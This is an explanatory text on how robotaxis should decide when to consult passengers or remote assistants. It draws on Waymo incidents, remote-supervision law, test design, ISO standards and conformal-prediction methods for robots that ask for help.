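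Suppose a driverless car in Germany comes up behind a truck parked next to a solid centre line. The car stops, proposes to cross the line and sends its camera pictures to a remote supervisor, who approves or refuses. Unlike a driver in the car, the supervisor has a legal role in this decision and isn't in a hurry to get somewhere. Even with the supervisor's approval, the car still has to check the oncoming lane itself, as it would with a driver's.

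May Mobility, an American company, works in a similar way without such a law. It told Markey that its assistants can suggest or approve choices that would take the car outside its pre-approved behaviour. Both approaches benefit from making the car work out a proposal before it asks. A person can judge "May I cross the line here and return after 20 metres?" more quickly than they can plan a path themselves, and the record shows exactly what they approved.

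The German trigger would probably have produced fewer questions in the blackout. Crossing a junction with failed lights doesn't in itself break a rule, because the ordinary priority rules apply, so the car would not need approval at each one. But if a flood closed a hundred streets, supervisors could face a queue of requests, and the Act sets no limit on how many cars one supervisor may look after. Its rule that the car should reach a minimal risk condition before asking helps only if the car stops out of the way, since cars stopped safely in their lanes can still block fire engines.

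### Which questions to send to whom

A remote assistant can help if the answer is visible from outside the car and the car can wait safely for it. The assistant usually knows nothing about the passenger's plans. Motional, another company that replied to Markey, gives its staff no access to the cameras or microphones inside the car, so they cannot see a suitcase or a walking stick.

| Question | Who should answer | Why |
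|---|---|---|
| Which lane do these cones close? | Remote assistant | The cones are visible on camera, and the car can wait |
| Are the lights out across the district? | Remote staff, once for all cars | The same answer holds for every car |
| Shall I stop 60 metres short or go round the block? | Passenger | It depends on luggage, health and hurry |
| Is that cyclist about to pull out? | Nobody | The moment is over before an answer arrives |
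| May I stop in this fire lane? | Nobody | The rule is already settled |

An employee could call the passenger and pass on the answer, but this would take a minute or more of the employee's time when the passenger could just press a button on the screen. A call makes more sense when the passenger can't use the screen, or when the trip has ended somewhere unexpected and the passenger needs help to continue.

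The blocked bay may involve both the passenger and a remote assistant. Motional describes a car that stops in a pick-up or drop-off area and sends a proposed plan to the company's staff. They can approve it or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get past the blockage instead of waiting for it to clear. An assistant might also see on camera that the van's driver is closing the doors and about to leave.

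If the car asks the assistant first and the passenger afterwards, it may run out of time. In the earlier example of a late detection, the passenger had 24 seconds to choose the nearby kerb. If the assistant takes ten of those seconds, the chance that the passenger replies in time falls from about 80% to 61%. The car should ask both at once. If the assistant then reports that the van is leaving, the car can withdraw its question to the passenger and use the bay.

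## Passengers who want to intervene, and passengers who do not answer

A remote assistant waits for a request from the car, but a passenger may speak first. Passengers ask the car to stop, take another route or hurry, and they sometimes notice a problem before the software detects it. Others don't respond when the car needs a reply because they are asleep, ill or looking at a phone. A robotaxi operator needs rules for both groups, since nobody on board has a duty to watch the road or answer questions.

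### What a "pull over" request does

Waymo riders can use the app to change the destination, make the car pull over or cancel the trip, according to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*. The car's screen also has a Pull Over button. Capital One's *A Guide to Using Waymo Taxis* explains that the car then finds a safe place to stop, so the button does not work like an emergency brake.

*Context aware stopping for autonomous vehicles* (Dyer, Torres and colleagues, 2022), a patent granted to Waymo, describes how the car's response could depend on the stage of the trip. Waymo's cars may not follow this design.

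| Stage of the trip | What the car does when the rider asks it to stop |
|---|---|
| Just after pick-up, for instance still in the parking lot | Stops where it is, and may wait if the rider leaves the door open to fetch something |
| In traffic | Drives to the nearest free pull-over spot on its map |
| Near the destination, not yet pulling in | Stops at the closest available place |
| Near the destination, already pulling in | Ignores the request and completes the stop |

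The patent gives 100 metres or one minute as examples of "near the destination". At 30 km/h, a robotaxi covers 500 metres in one minute, so if it were 300 metres from a blocked bay, it would still be in traffic by the first measure but near its destination by the second.

In traffic, the rider may have to wait while the car looks for a place to stop. If it finds none within a short period (the patent suggests about five minutes), it may stop on the shoulder or in the lane. At 30 km/h it would travel 2.5 kilometres in that time. A rider who has spotted a café can wait that long, but one who is about to be sick can't, and the car can't distinguish between them if there is only one button. A second button, marked "I need to get out now", would let the car accept a less convenient place sooner, such as a quiet side street where it briefly blocks the lane. The car should still refuse to stop in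 a junction or on a level crossing.

The car should also announce the delay: "I'll stop in about 300 metres, after the bridge." Otherwise, a rider cannot tell whether the car is looking for a safe place to stop or has ignored the request.

### Two accounts of a stop in Austin

Becky Levin Navarro said that a Waymo taking her and her friends to a bar in Austin did not let them out there and drove on in the wrong direction. They asked to get out, but the car headed east, turned around, and stopped beside a highway, where they still could not get out. A support employee told them, "there's no way for us to just physically move the cars". Navarro said the doors opened only after the women threatened to livestream the incident.

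Waymo disputed this in The Daily Dot's *'Zero stars': Waymo drives past passengers' drop-off location*, saying that the riders had pressed a button that made the car pull over on a 30 mph road with a sidewalk. It said they could have left safely at any time by pulling the door handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it, and that its staff never unlocked the car remotely.

Both accounts may be partly true. Somebody who pulls a handle once and finds the door still shut will reasonably conclude that it is locked. The detour also resembles an option in the patent, in which a car that cannot stop immediately drives round and returns to where the rider pressed the button. There is no evidence that this happened in Austin, but riders who experienced it without an explanation would probably feel that the car would not let them out.

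The car could prevent much of this confusion by notifying passengers when it stops, "You can get out on the right. Pull the handle twice." It could also offer to drive on to a better spot. The women apparently wanted the car moved more than they wanted the door opened, and the employee had no way to move it.

### A rider whose car kept circling

In December 2024 Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from Los Angeles, was taking a Waymo to the airport in Phoenix when it began to drive in circles in a parking lot. He called customer support and filmed the call. According to Fortune (2025), the employee said there might be a "routing issue" but could do little to stop the car. Johns asked whether somebody had hacked it and whether Waymo would pay if he missed his flight. The answers were so evasive that he suspected he was talking to a bot.

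Waymo said that the incident delayed Johns by five minutes, Bacon reported in *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*. He caught his plane, but while the car was circling he couldn't have known that the delay would be short. He told KTRK's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) that he had wondered whether he would have to jump into the driver's seat if the car reached a tenth loop. That would have been an unplanned handover to a passenger.

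The car apparently detected nothing wrong, so it had no reason to consult anyone. A simple count of repeated passes would have helped. If the car passes the same point three times without a reason such as a blocked bay, it should stop in a parking space and send a request to a remote assistant. The passenger's call is also useful evidence, because he realized the trip had gone wrong before the software detected it. An employee who takes such a call should at least be able to trigger the same stop the passenger can request with the button.

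An invented case in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, the training material with the hospital pick-up, shows how valuable a passenger's alarm could be. A robotaxi called RoboCab relies on an outdated map at a construction site and drives 500 metres in the oncoming lane. Other drivers honk, but the car doesn't contact a remote assistant. The passengers try to get help, but support takes two minutes to respond. The remote operator then needs only ten seconds to put the car back in its lane, though the car hits two traffic cones on the way.

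At 30 km/h the car covers those 500 metres in one minute, so an answer after two minutes comes too late. When a passenger raises the alarm, the car should therefore also automatically check its position and whether other vehicles are coming towards it. But it shouldn't stop on the spot just because a frightened passenger asks, since stopping in the oncoming lane could make a collision more likely.

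### When the danger is outside the car

In September 2024 a man stepped in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and asked the passenger, Amina V., for her phone number. A second man joined him, and the car stayed where it was because they were blocking its path. She called support, and the employee told her staff had seen the situation through the cameras. She later said she had felt "powerless", according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, which drew on Washington Post interviews with her and three other passengers.

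Waymo replied that riders can call emergency services through the app, speak to support, change their destination or use "pull over" at any point in the trip. The last two are nearly useless to a rider in Amina V.'s position, because her car had already stopped and couldn't drive to the original destination or a new one.

She needed the car to leave. A passenger cannot authorise it to drive at people, but she can tell it that the men in front of it are threatening her and not crossing the street, which its software may not infer. The car could then keep its doors locked, back away if the road behind is clear, and stop somewhere busy and well lit. If it cannot move safely, it can use its loudspeaker to tell the men that staff are watching and have called the police.

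It isn't obvious whether a threatened passenger is better off in a moving car or a stopped one. Waymo warns riders on a help page about personal security that the car may remain stationary until the police arrive. Stopping makes the car easier for officers to find, but also easier for an attacker to reach. The company can send the police the car's live location, so the car should normally drive away when it can and meet them at an agreed place.

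### What passengers want a say in

*Designing for Dignity while Driving*, a 2025 study by Queensland researchers Ma, Gomez and colleagues, asked 16 blind and low-vision people what they would want from a self-driving car. The participants rode in groups of up to three in an eight-seat Kia, with a human driver who played the part of the automation and did not speak to them. The participants' average age was 56, and at least seven had driven legally before losing their sight.

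The participants wanted to take part in decisions about detours, delays and changes of route, and cared less about controlling the driving. One said that if the car told him of an accident ahead, he would want to ask whether there was another way, even in an area he didn't know. Participants also wanted to be able to take part throughout the trip, not only when they entered the destination. A few would have liked to sit in the driver's seat, mainly for the experience. One man, blind from birth, said he was always dreaming about driving.

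They did not want a constant commentary. Several described it as stressful, and some found it almost mocking to hear about a bicycle they could neither see nor do anything about. They preferred to ask for information when they wanted it, mostly by voice, such as "What just happened?" after a sudden stop. News of a blocked drop-off is different because the passenger can act on it. One participant wanted to know whether the car would stop on the driveway, across it, or at the path to the front door. For someone who can't see the street, a stop on the wrong side of a driveway may mean searching for the house with a cane.

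People stated these preferences during a drive, but nobody in the Kia had to choose a route under time pressure. The result still agrees well with the division between strategic and operational decisions. It also shows that the car must be able to read the options aloud, and repeat them if the passenger asks, as well as show a map on a screen.

### When nobody answers

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on the way home from a party in Los Angeles. Nearly an hour after his six-minute trip ended, he woke to find firefighters at the open door. A remote assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers before calling 911.

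Austin's emergency services call such cases "sleepers". The Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* reports that the services recorded 99 in Waymo's first nine months in the city, about one every three days. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials put the number in San Francisco at 250 in 2025. The companies publish no figures of their own, so outsiders cannot work out the rate per ride.

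A remote assistant usually begins by speaking through the car's speakers and looking at the passenger through the interior cameras. Waymo says its support staff are also trained to call the passenger's mobile phone if they can't connect through the car. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require a call to 911. When the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack.

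Calling for help is reasonable even though it is usually unnecessary. If 3% of calls concern someone who needs a hospital, calling is worthwhile when the harm it prevents in such a case is more than about 33 times the cost of sending a crew. For a heart attack, the harm prevented is surely much greater than that. But the city, not the company, pays for the crew's time. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated vehicles, argues that this removes much of the company's incentive to solve such problems itself.

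Better ways of waking people would reduce the number of calls. Suppose the car turned on the cabin lights, sounded an alarm and rang the rider's phone for one more minute, and that this woke 70% of the sleepers but none of the people who were ill. Austin would then have received about 32 calls instead of 99, and the share involving someone who needed a hospital would have risen to about 9%. The three or so people who were ill would have waited a minute longer for help. The company could easily make up for this by starting earlier, since in Kasendar's case most of an hour passed between the end of the trip and the arrival of the firefighters.

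A question about the drop-off can give the car an early hint that a rider is asleep. Suppose that 2% of late-night riders are asleep and that 20% of the others don't answer within 24 seconds. If a rider doesn't answer in that time, the chance that they are asleep is about 9%. Suppose the car then circles the block for four minutes with the question still on the screen, and by the end 5% of the awake riders still haven't answered. The chance that a silent rider is asleep is now about 29%, which justifies a louder prompt but not an emergency call.

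The default action for the blocked bay therefore has to cover more than a choice between the kerb and another lap.

| What the default must settle | If the rider is probably just busy | If the rider may be asleep or ill |
|---|---|---|
| Where to stop | The nearest suitable kerb | A place where the car can stand for an hour and an ambulance can reach it |
| Whom to contact | Nobody, a message on the screen is enough | A remote assistant, then the emergency services |
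| The doors | The rider opens them | Locked against strangers, but easy for rescuers to open |
| When the trip ends | When the rider gets out | When a person has confirmed that the rider is all right |

Rescuers need to know how to open the doors without studying the vehicle first. The fire chief of Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, wants all companies to use one standard procedure, because a crew with a four-minute response time can't look up each make of car.

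Whether a car should stop in a medical emergency depends on the circumstances. In December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo on her way to a San Francisco hospital. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called her and then 911. It may be better to keep driving if a hospital is two minutes away, but to stop if a passenger isn't breathing and may need a bystander's help immediately. The emergency dispatcher is best placed to decide, so the remote assistant should be able to pass on the dispatcher's instruction and send the car to a new destination.

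Knightley and Avis (2024), in *Automated Passenger Services*, a study for the British government, list 66 things that drivers of buses, coaches and private hire cars do for passengers besides driving. In their own judgement, 21 of these are difficult or impossible to replace without staff on board, including recognising medical emergencies and noticing that the vehicle needs to stop because of a problem with a passenger. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the technical supervisor to contact the passengers immediately when the car goes into its minimal risk condition.

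A car can also leave too early. In another invented RoboCab case, a passenger getting out at an airport taps "open trunk", but the trunk, with his suitcase and medication inside, fails to open. The app shows its normal end-of-trip screen and the car drives off. The company classes the suitcase as lost property, and he gets it back two days later. The car never properly responded to his request. It should have stayed, or contacted support, until the trunk opened or he cancelled the request.

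### Groups, children, drunk riders and riders who don't speak the language

Passengers in the same car may want different things. Suppose two of three riders would rather walk from a nearby kerb than circle the block again. Circling would mean a loss of 4 units for each of them, while walking would mean a loss of 60 for the third rider, who uses a cane. A majority vote would make her walk. Comparing total losses favours circling, since 8 is less than 60, but the car rarely knows these numbers, and riders may exaggerate them. A workable rule is to let any rider veto a stop they can't manage, and let the person who booked choose among the remaining options. Anyone on board should be able to request a stop, because an unnecessary stop is less serious than keeping someone in the car against their will.

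The person who booked the ride may not be in the car. If a parent orders a ride for a teenager, a question in the app reaches the parent, who can't see the street. The car should also ask on its own screen, and the parent could set limits beforehand, such as no drop-off more than 50 metres from the school gate.

Children and drunk riders also raise the question of when staff should override passengers. In July 2026 a Waymo carrying two 15-year-olds stopped in a parking lot in San Mateo, California, and waited for the police. The teenagers had allegedly been drinking and firing gel-bead guns from the car. LCCN's *Robotaxi Becomes Robocop* (2026) first describes the car as stopping itself, but then reports in more detail that an employee watching the interior cameras mistook a toy for a real firearm, and the company immobilised the car remotely. Neuman's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders,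 raising privacy concerns* (2026) covers the objections to this kind of monitoring.

The decision is defensible if the employee honestly believed the gun was real, because other people were at risk. Drunkenness alone is a weaker reason, since taking drunk people home is one of the most useful things a taxi does. If a drunk rider asks to get out on a dark road without a pavement, the car should stop at the next place that has one and offer to continue the trip.

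Staff who can see inside the car through a camera may misjudge what they see and call the police, but without a camera they can't tell whether a silent passenger is breathing, so they have to call an ambulance. A company could limit the intrusion on passengers' privacy by turning on the live picture only after a passenger fails to respond, or after a sensor or another person reports a danger, and by telling the passengers when it does so.

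Someone who cannot read the question may tap an answer at random. If the rider is equally likely to prefer either option, the invented losses used earlier give an expected loss of 2 for circling without asking and 4.5 for asking and then following a random tap. The car should therefore use the language set in the rider's app, show the two stopping places on a map with walking times, and act on its default if it shares no language with the rider. Pictures also help riders who speak the language but have difficulty reading.

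### Late for the train

In the RoboCab case about the limits of a passenger's authority, a man going to a busy railway station selects "fastest route" and adds a note asking the car not to "drive like a tourist". During the ride he repeatedly tells it to drive faster. The car slows near a school, and later passes cyclists and double-parked cars smoothly but slowly. He misses his train by three minutes and complains that "fastest" was misleading, because an ordinary taxi driver would have been less cautious.

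The company replies that the car followed its safety policy. Its engineers add that the setting affects the choice of route but not the safety margins or the resulting speeds.

The engineers' rule is right. The passenger may choose the route because he bears most of the consequences, such as a toll or a later arrival. The margin around a cyclist protects the cyclist, who hasn't agreed to take a risk so that somebody else can catch a train. Saving three minutes would also have been hard. If the trip was five kilometres long and the car averaged 30 km/h, it took ten minutes. To do it in seven, the car would have had to average 43 km/h, past a school and through streets full of parked cars.

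But some of what slows a car down is meant for comfort rather than safety. A manufacturer may limit acceleration so that passengers can read, or have the car stay behind a slow bus because changing lanes is unpleasant. A passenger in a hurry could reasonably give up some of that comfort. The software should therefore store comfort settings separately from safety limits, and let a request to drive faster change only the comfort settings. A request to drive more gently is easier to grant, as long as the car doesn't obstruct the traffic behind it.

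| Request | What the car can change | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| "Take another way" | The route | Its operational design domain |
| "Drive faster" | The route, acceleration, optional lane changes | Speed limits and distances to other people |
| "Stop here" | The stopping place | Lawful and safe places only |
| "Don't stop for those men" | The direction, if another way is clear | Never driving at people |

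The passenger also has a fair complaint about the wording. "Fastest route" describes the roads, but he took it as a promise about the driving. The car could call the option "quickest roads, normal driving", and it could have told him at the start, "We'll probably get there three minutes after your train leaves." He might then have gone to another station or taken a later train. His repeated requests to hurry achieved nothing, and the car should have explained why after the first one.

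The trainer's guide for RoboCab describes how keeping a person in control can sometimes make the vehicle less safe. In this case, control and safety conflict less than the passenger's complaint suggests. He had a real choice of route, and would have had more choices if the car had given him an honest estimate earlier.

### Who answers for a passenger's choice

Riders do not know who is responsible when something goes wrong. One rider interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* asked whose fault it would be if the car he was riding in hit somebody. Responsibility should depend on what the passenger decided.

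In the hospital case, the app offered the main entrance, and the patient accepted. The ambulance that the car blocked was approaching with its lights on but its siren off, because drivers there have instructions to turn it off at the entrance. The patient couldn't have foreseen this, so the company should answer for the blocked entrance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act supports this view, since it makes the company responsible to the regulator for the driving.

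The passenger is more plausibly responsible for acts that the car neither suggested nor controls, such as climbing into the driver's seat or inventing an emergency to make the car stop. Opening a door into a cyclist's path is an intermediate case, because the passenger pulls the handle, but the car chose where to stop and its sensors may have detected the cyclist. If the car gave no warning, the company should bear part of the blame.

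A passenger who doesn't answer hasn't made a choice. If the car takes its default action and somebody is hurt, the company can't reasonably argue that the passenger had a chance to object, particularly if the passenger was asleep. The car's records should show which options it offered, how it described them, and whether the passenger chose one or the car used its default.

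## Writing and testing a consultation rule for the blocked drop-off

The company has to write its consultation rule precisely enough for a tester to tell from the car's records whether the car followed it.

### A sample requirement

The requirement below is an example for the opening scene and does not come from any company or standard. The robotaxi drives at 30 km/h. As before, when it is 100 metres from the bay, it must commit to a kerb 60 metres short of the bay.

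| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The car predicts that the bay will be occupied on arrival, at least two other options remain, and the expected gain from an answer exceeds the cost of the question |
| Person asked | The riders on board, by voice and on the car's screen, and in the app of the person who booked |
| Options offered | Two or three, all of which the software has already found lawful and safe, each with its walking distance, any steps or high kerbs, and the extra travel time |
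| Latest moment for the question | 20 seconds before the first of these options closes |
| Time to answer | Until the chosen option closes |
| Default action | Circle the block once with the question still on the screen, then stop at the nearest kerb that meets the riders' recorded access needs |
| Record | When the car detected the van, the estimates it used, the options and their descriptions, the answer or silence, and where the car stopped |

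At 30 km/h the car covers 167 metres in 20 seconds, so it must ask about the kerb at least 267 metres before the bay. If it detects the van at 300 metres, the software has four seconds to check the options and begin speaking. If it detects the van at 250 metres, it can no longer offer the kerb, so it tells the rider about the van and circles.

If the requirement said only, "The vehicle shall consult the passenger in good time when appropriate," two testers could disagree about the same test and neither could prove the other wrong. Say a tester parks a van in the bay, and the car asks its question 200 metres away, which leaves the rider 12 seconds to choose the kerb. One tester could pass the car because the rider still has time to answer, while another could fail it because a rider watching a film may need six seconds just to notice the question. Under the sample requirement, the car fails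 because it asked 67 metres too late.

A rule's number can be precise but badly chosen. With the answer times assumed earlier, which average 15 seconds, about 74% of riders would answer within 20 seconds. A company that wants 90% to answer in time has to allow about 35 seconds, so the car would have to ask nearly 390 metres before the bay. It could do so only if another vehicle or a kerb sensor had reported the van.

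The trigger is harder to test than the deadline because it depends on the car's estimate of what the rider wants. The company should therefore fix the cost values before the test, and the car should record its estimate whether or not it asks. The tests also need cases in which the car must not ask, such as when only one option is left.

### Measuring the errors

A car can follow its rule perfectly and still annoy riders if the rule is bad. Five measures show how well the rule works.

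| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed consultations | Cases where the car decided alone but should have asked, divided by all cases where it should have asked | Complaints won't reveal the misses where the car happened to guess right |
| Needless consultations | Cases where the car asked without enough to gain, divided by all cases where asking was not worthwhile | A low rate can still mean many questions if such cases are common |
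| Answer rate | Questions answered in time, divided by questions asked | It includes random taps |
| Time to answer | Seconds from the start of the question to the answer | It leaves out riders who were still deciding at the deadline |
| Outcome after the default | How often riders who didn't answer then moved the stop, complained or could not reach the door | Some unhappy riders say nothing |

A cutoff can make the measured time to answer much too short. If riders take 15 seconds on average but the car stops listening after 20, the recorded answers will average only about eight seconds. An engineer who relied on that figure might shorten the deadline and lose even more answers.

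Researchers who build household robots use similar measures. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) defines an "overask rate", the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot is uncertain, and an "overstep rate", the share of its confident decisions that are wrong. The overask rate closely matches needless consultations. The overstep rate differs from missed consultations because a lucky guess doesn't count as an overstep.

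They also describe an error that neither rate measures: the robot is right to ask but asks the wrong question. For example, someone wants a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite and an apple. A robotaxi makes the same mistake if it offers a wheelchair user a kerb without a ramp, so the tester should check the list of options as well as the decision to ask.

If the car asks more readily, it misses fewer worthwhile consultations but makes more needless ones. In this invented example, riders' answers would be worth the interruption at 300 of 1,000 blocked bays. The car scores each case by how useful an answer seems, and asks if the score is above a cut-off. The scores are normally distributed among both the 300 bays and the other 700, and average two standard deviations higher among the 300.

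| Setting | Missed consultations | Needless consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 20 of 300 | 216 of 700 |
| Middle cut-off | 48 of 300 | 111 of 700 |
| High cut-off | 93 of 300 | 47 of 700 |
| Better information, with the cut-off again in the middle | 20 of 300 | 47 of 700 |

Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. Both errors fall in the last row, where the car has more information about its riders and the two groups' average scores are three standard deviations apart. Riders might, for example, have recorded their access needs in the app. At the middle cut-off, each error rate is 16%, but 31% of the questions riders hear are needless because the cases in which the car should not ask outnumber those in which it should.

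### From a scene to a set of tests

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe how a situation develops and then vary its details. "A van is standing in the drop-off bay" becomes a usable scenario once they specify the car's speed, the distance at which it detects the van, and whether the van leaves. ISO 34505, the part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* that deals with test cases, requires each test case to have, beyond the scenario itself, an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform to run it on and an expected result.

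Five things matter most for the blocked bay: the time left before the kerb option closes (6, 24 or 168 seconds), the rider's need (none, a cane or a wheelchair), the rider's activity (looking out, watching a film or sleeping), the connection (working or lost) and the number of riders (one or three). These values give 108 combinations, seven of which are in the table.

| Time left | Need | Activity | Connection | Riders | Expected result | Where to test it |
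|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 s | None | Looking out | Working | 1 | The car asks within four seconds | Simulation, then passenger simulator |
| 6 s | None | Looking out | Working | 1 | The car notifies the rider and circles | Simulation |
| 168 s | None | Film | Working | 1 | The car waits for a break but asks before its deadline | Passenger simulator |
| 24 s | Wheelchair | Looking out | Working | 1 | The car offers only kerbs with a ramp | Simulation, then road trial |
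| 24 s | Cane (one rider) | Film | Working | 3 | Any rider can rule out a stop | Passenger simulator |
| 24 s | None | Asleep | Working | 1 | The car circles, then prompts more loudly and alerts a remote assistant | Simulation, then road trial with an actor |
| 168 s | Cane | Looking out | Lost after the question | 1 | The question stays on the car's screen and the default still works | Simulation, then road trial |

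A computer can simulate all 108 combinations at many speeds and check deadlines, menus and defaults, but its simulated riders answer only as programmed. Measuring how long people take to answer a real question requires real people, so some tests need a passenger simulator like the one in the When2Talk experiment, but with choices that change where the car goes. Testing every combination this way, with 20 rides each, would take 2,160 rides, so the company should reserve the passenger simulator for cases where human behaviour is the main unknown.

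A road trial is needed when the result depends on the street or the passenger's walk. Testers can't learn from the simulator that the map is missing a guardrail, or that a person with a cane finds 60 metres uphill too far. For the trial, the company can block the bay with its own van and have a colleague ready to help anyone dropped at a bad kerb.

Regulators combine methods in a similar way. The UN's approach adds audits to the simulation, track and road tests mentioned earlier. It also requires independent validation of the virtual tests, as Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues (2025) note in *D6.3 Lessons learned and policy recommendations*, a report from an EU-funded project. For the consultation rule, this validation could mean comparing the simulated answer times with those of people in the passenger simulator, and later with those of paying riders.

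### What the ISO standards cover

ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), gives guidance on using scenarios to evaluate an automated car's safety during development. The general method suits the blocked bay, but the standard covers only motorways and similar roads with restricted access, and it leaves out the human-machine interface, comfort and traffic flow. The blocked bay is on a city street, the question to the rider is part of the interface, and the usual harm is an unwanted walk or a delay.

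ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), comes closer. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the specification has a gap or the system doesn't perform well enough. It applies to Levels 1 to 5, on any road, and covers foreseeable misuse, as well as remote assistance that can lead to safety hazards. In the introduction, ISO lists "divergent human expectations" among the possible causes of hazardous behaviour.

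The company should analyse a case under ISO 21448 if a rider expects to get out onto a pavement but steps into traffic, if the menu offers a kerb that forces a wheelchair user into the road, or if riders foreseeably tap an option without reading it. The standard doesn't cover a rider having to walk further than they wanted, because that isn't a safety hazard. It also excludes deliberate abuse. Faults such as a broken screen fall under ISO 26262 instead.

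ISO 21448 has separate chapters on known scenarios, unknown scenarios, and what to do once the cars are in use. The drop-off behind a guardrail in China shows why all of these are necessary. Nobody could have put it in a test matrix without knowing the map lacked the guardrail, but after one complaint, the company can add the guardrail to the map and look for similar places.

Neither standard specifies an acceptable rate of missed or needless consultations for a blocked bay. A company can use their methods, but it has to set these limits itself or agree on them with a regulator.

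### Calibrating the decision to ask

The car's estimates of what riders want may be too confident. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for correcting this. It uses past cases to set a cut-off, removes every option whose estimated probability falls below it, and guarantees how often the right option will remain.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to robots that use a language model to plan their actions. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The system, KnowNo, has the language model list four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and reads off the model's confidence in each. If the confidence is above the cut-off for exactly one option, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person.

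To set the cut-off, the researchers collect N past cases with known right answers. Each case gets a score:

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the right answer

They choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The critical score, q, is the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that the model gives a confidence of at least 1 − q.

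Suppose a robotaxi company has 400 blocked drop-offs where riders have said what they wanted, and chooses ε = 0.1. The position is 401 × 0.9, which rounds up to 361. If the 361st score is 0.72, the cut-off is 0.28. A car that gives the nearby kerb 0.55, the lap 0.35 and the side entrance 0.10 keeps the first two and asks about them. A car that gives the kerb 0.80 and the lap 0.15 stops at the kerb without asking.

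The rule is guaranteed to keep the right option with a probability of at least 1 − ε, provided the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 361 is 361/401, or just over 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model leads to more questions. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards certain answer letters, KnowNo still reached its target, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with a better model.

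In the kitchen test with that better model, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of cases, compared with 62% when the robot never asked for help. KnowNo asked in two cases out of three, while a simpler method with the same success rate asked in 81%. Even KnowNo's rate would tire most taxi passengers, but the rate for a robotaxi might be much lower, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous instructions in the test.

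The 90% is an average over possible sets of past cases as well as over new cases. With any one set of 400 past cases, the company can be 99% sure only that the rate is at least about 86%. To be 99% sure of at least 90%, it would have to calibrate for about 93%. Ren and colleagues make a similar correction.

The guarantee is also an average over riders. If the right option is kept for 92% of riders who don't use a wheelchair but only 50% of those who do, and one rider in twenty uses a wheelchair, the overall figure is still about 90%. The company can calibrate separately for wheelchair users if it has enough of their trips.

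### What breaks the guarantee

The method requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the order of the cases changes. A move to another city can easily violate this condition.

Suppose a car always assigns a confidence of 0.8 to the nearby kerb and 0.2 to the lap. In a flat city, 8% of riders prefer the lap. Calibration with 400 of these riders gives a cut-off of 0.8, which only the kerb meets, so the car never asks. It is right 92% of the time, which meets the 90% target. In a hilly, rainy city where 30% prefer the lap, the same car still never asks and is right only 70% of the time. Its confidence has not changed, so nothing in the car reveals the problem. Accuracy could fall in the same way in a flat city that gains many older riders.

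The company's own changes can also break the condition. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that changing a system's control policy can change the later cases and invalidate the guarantee. For example, if a new app encourages riders with luggage to choose the side entrance when they book, fewer of them will arrive at blocked bays.

To notice such changes, the company can ask a random sample of riders what they wanted, including riders the car didn't consult. If the rule should keep the right option in 90% of cases, that option will be missing in about 10 cases out of 100. Chance alone would produce 20 or more misses in only about one in 500 such samples, so the company should recalibrate if it finds that many.

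The guarantee for KnowNo also assumes that people answer faithfully and that the robot can carry out the chosen plan. The second assumption often failed in the kitchen, where 87% of the robot's plans were correct but it completed only 76% of tasks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) calls this assumption unrealistic. Its method adds "none of the above" to the options and calibrates the language model together with the robot's actual skills. The robot acts if one workable option survives, asks the user if several do, and requests human intervention if only "none of the above" remains. In that last case, a robotaxi could contact a remote assistant instead of offering its rider two unsuitable kerbs.

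Liang and colleagues keep KnowNo's cut-off but first have the language model explain which options are valid, using worked examples from a knowledge base. This makes the model's confidence more informative, which reduces unnecessary questions. Such help may be necessary, because *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, overestimate how well they understand vague commands when they have no specific guidance. So a company shouldn't simply tell such a model to ask when it is unsure.

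A conformal cut-off does not account for how much the choice matters. If both kerbs are equally good for the rider, both may pass it, and the car will ask a pointless question. The robot in *MIGU* (2026) avoids this by asking only if the expected value of asking is higher than that of acting at once, much like the earlier cost calculation for the bay. A car could use calibration to choose the options and the cost calculation to decide whether to ask. But if it acts without asking while several options remain, it may choose the wrong one, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies to the final stop.

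### Testing whether reasons change the decision

Some developers now use vision-language models to choose manoeuvres and explain them. The explanation may sound sensible even if it didn't influence the choice. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tests this by changing the reasons and circumstances given to a model and observing whether its decision changes.

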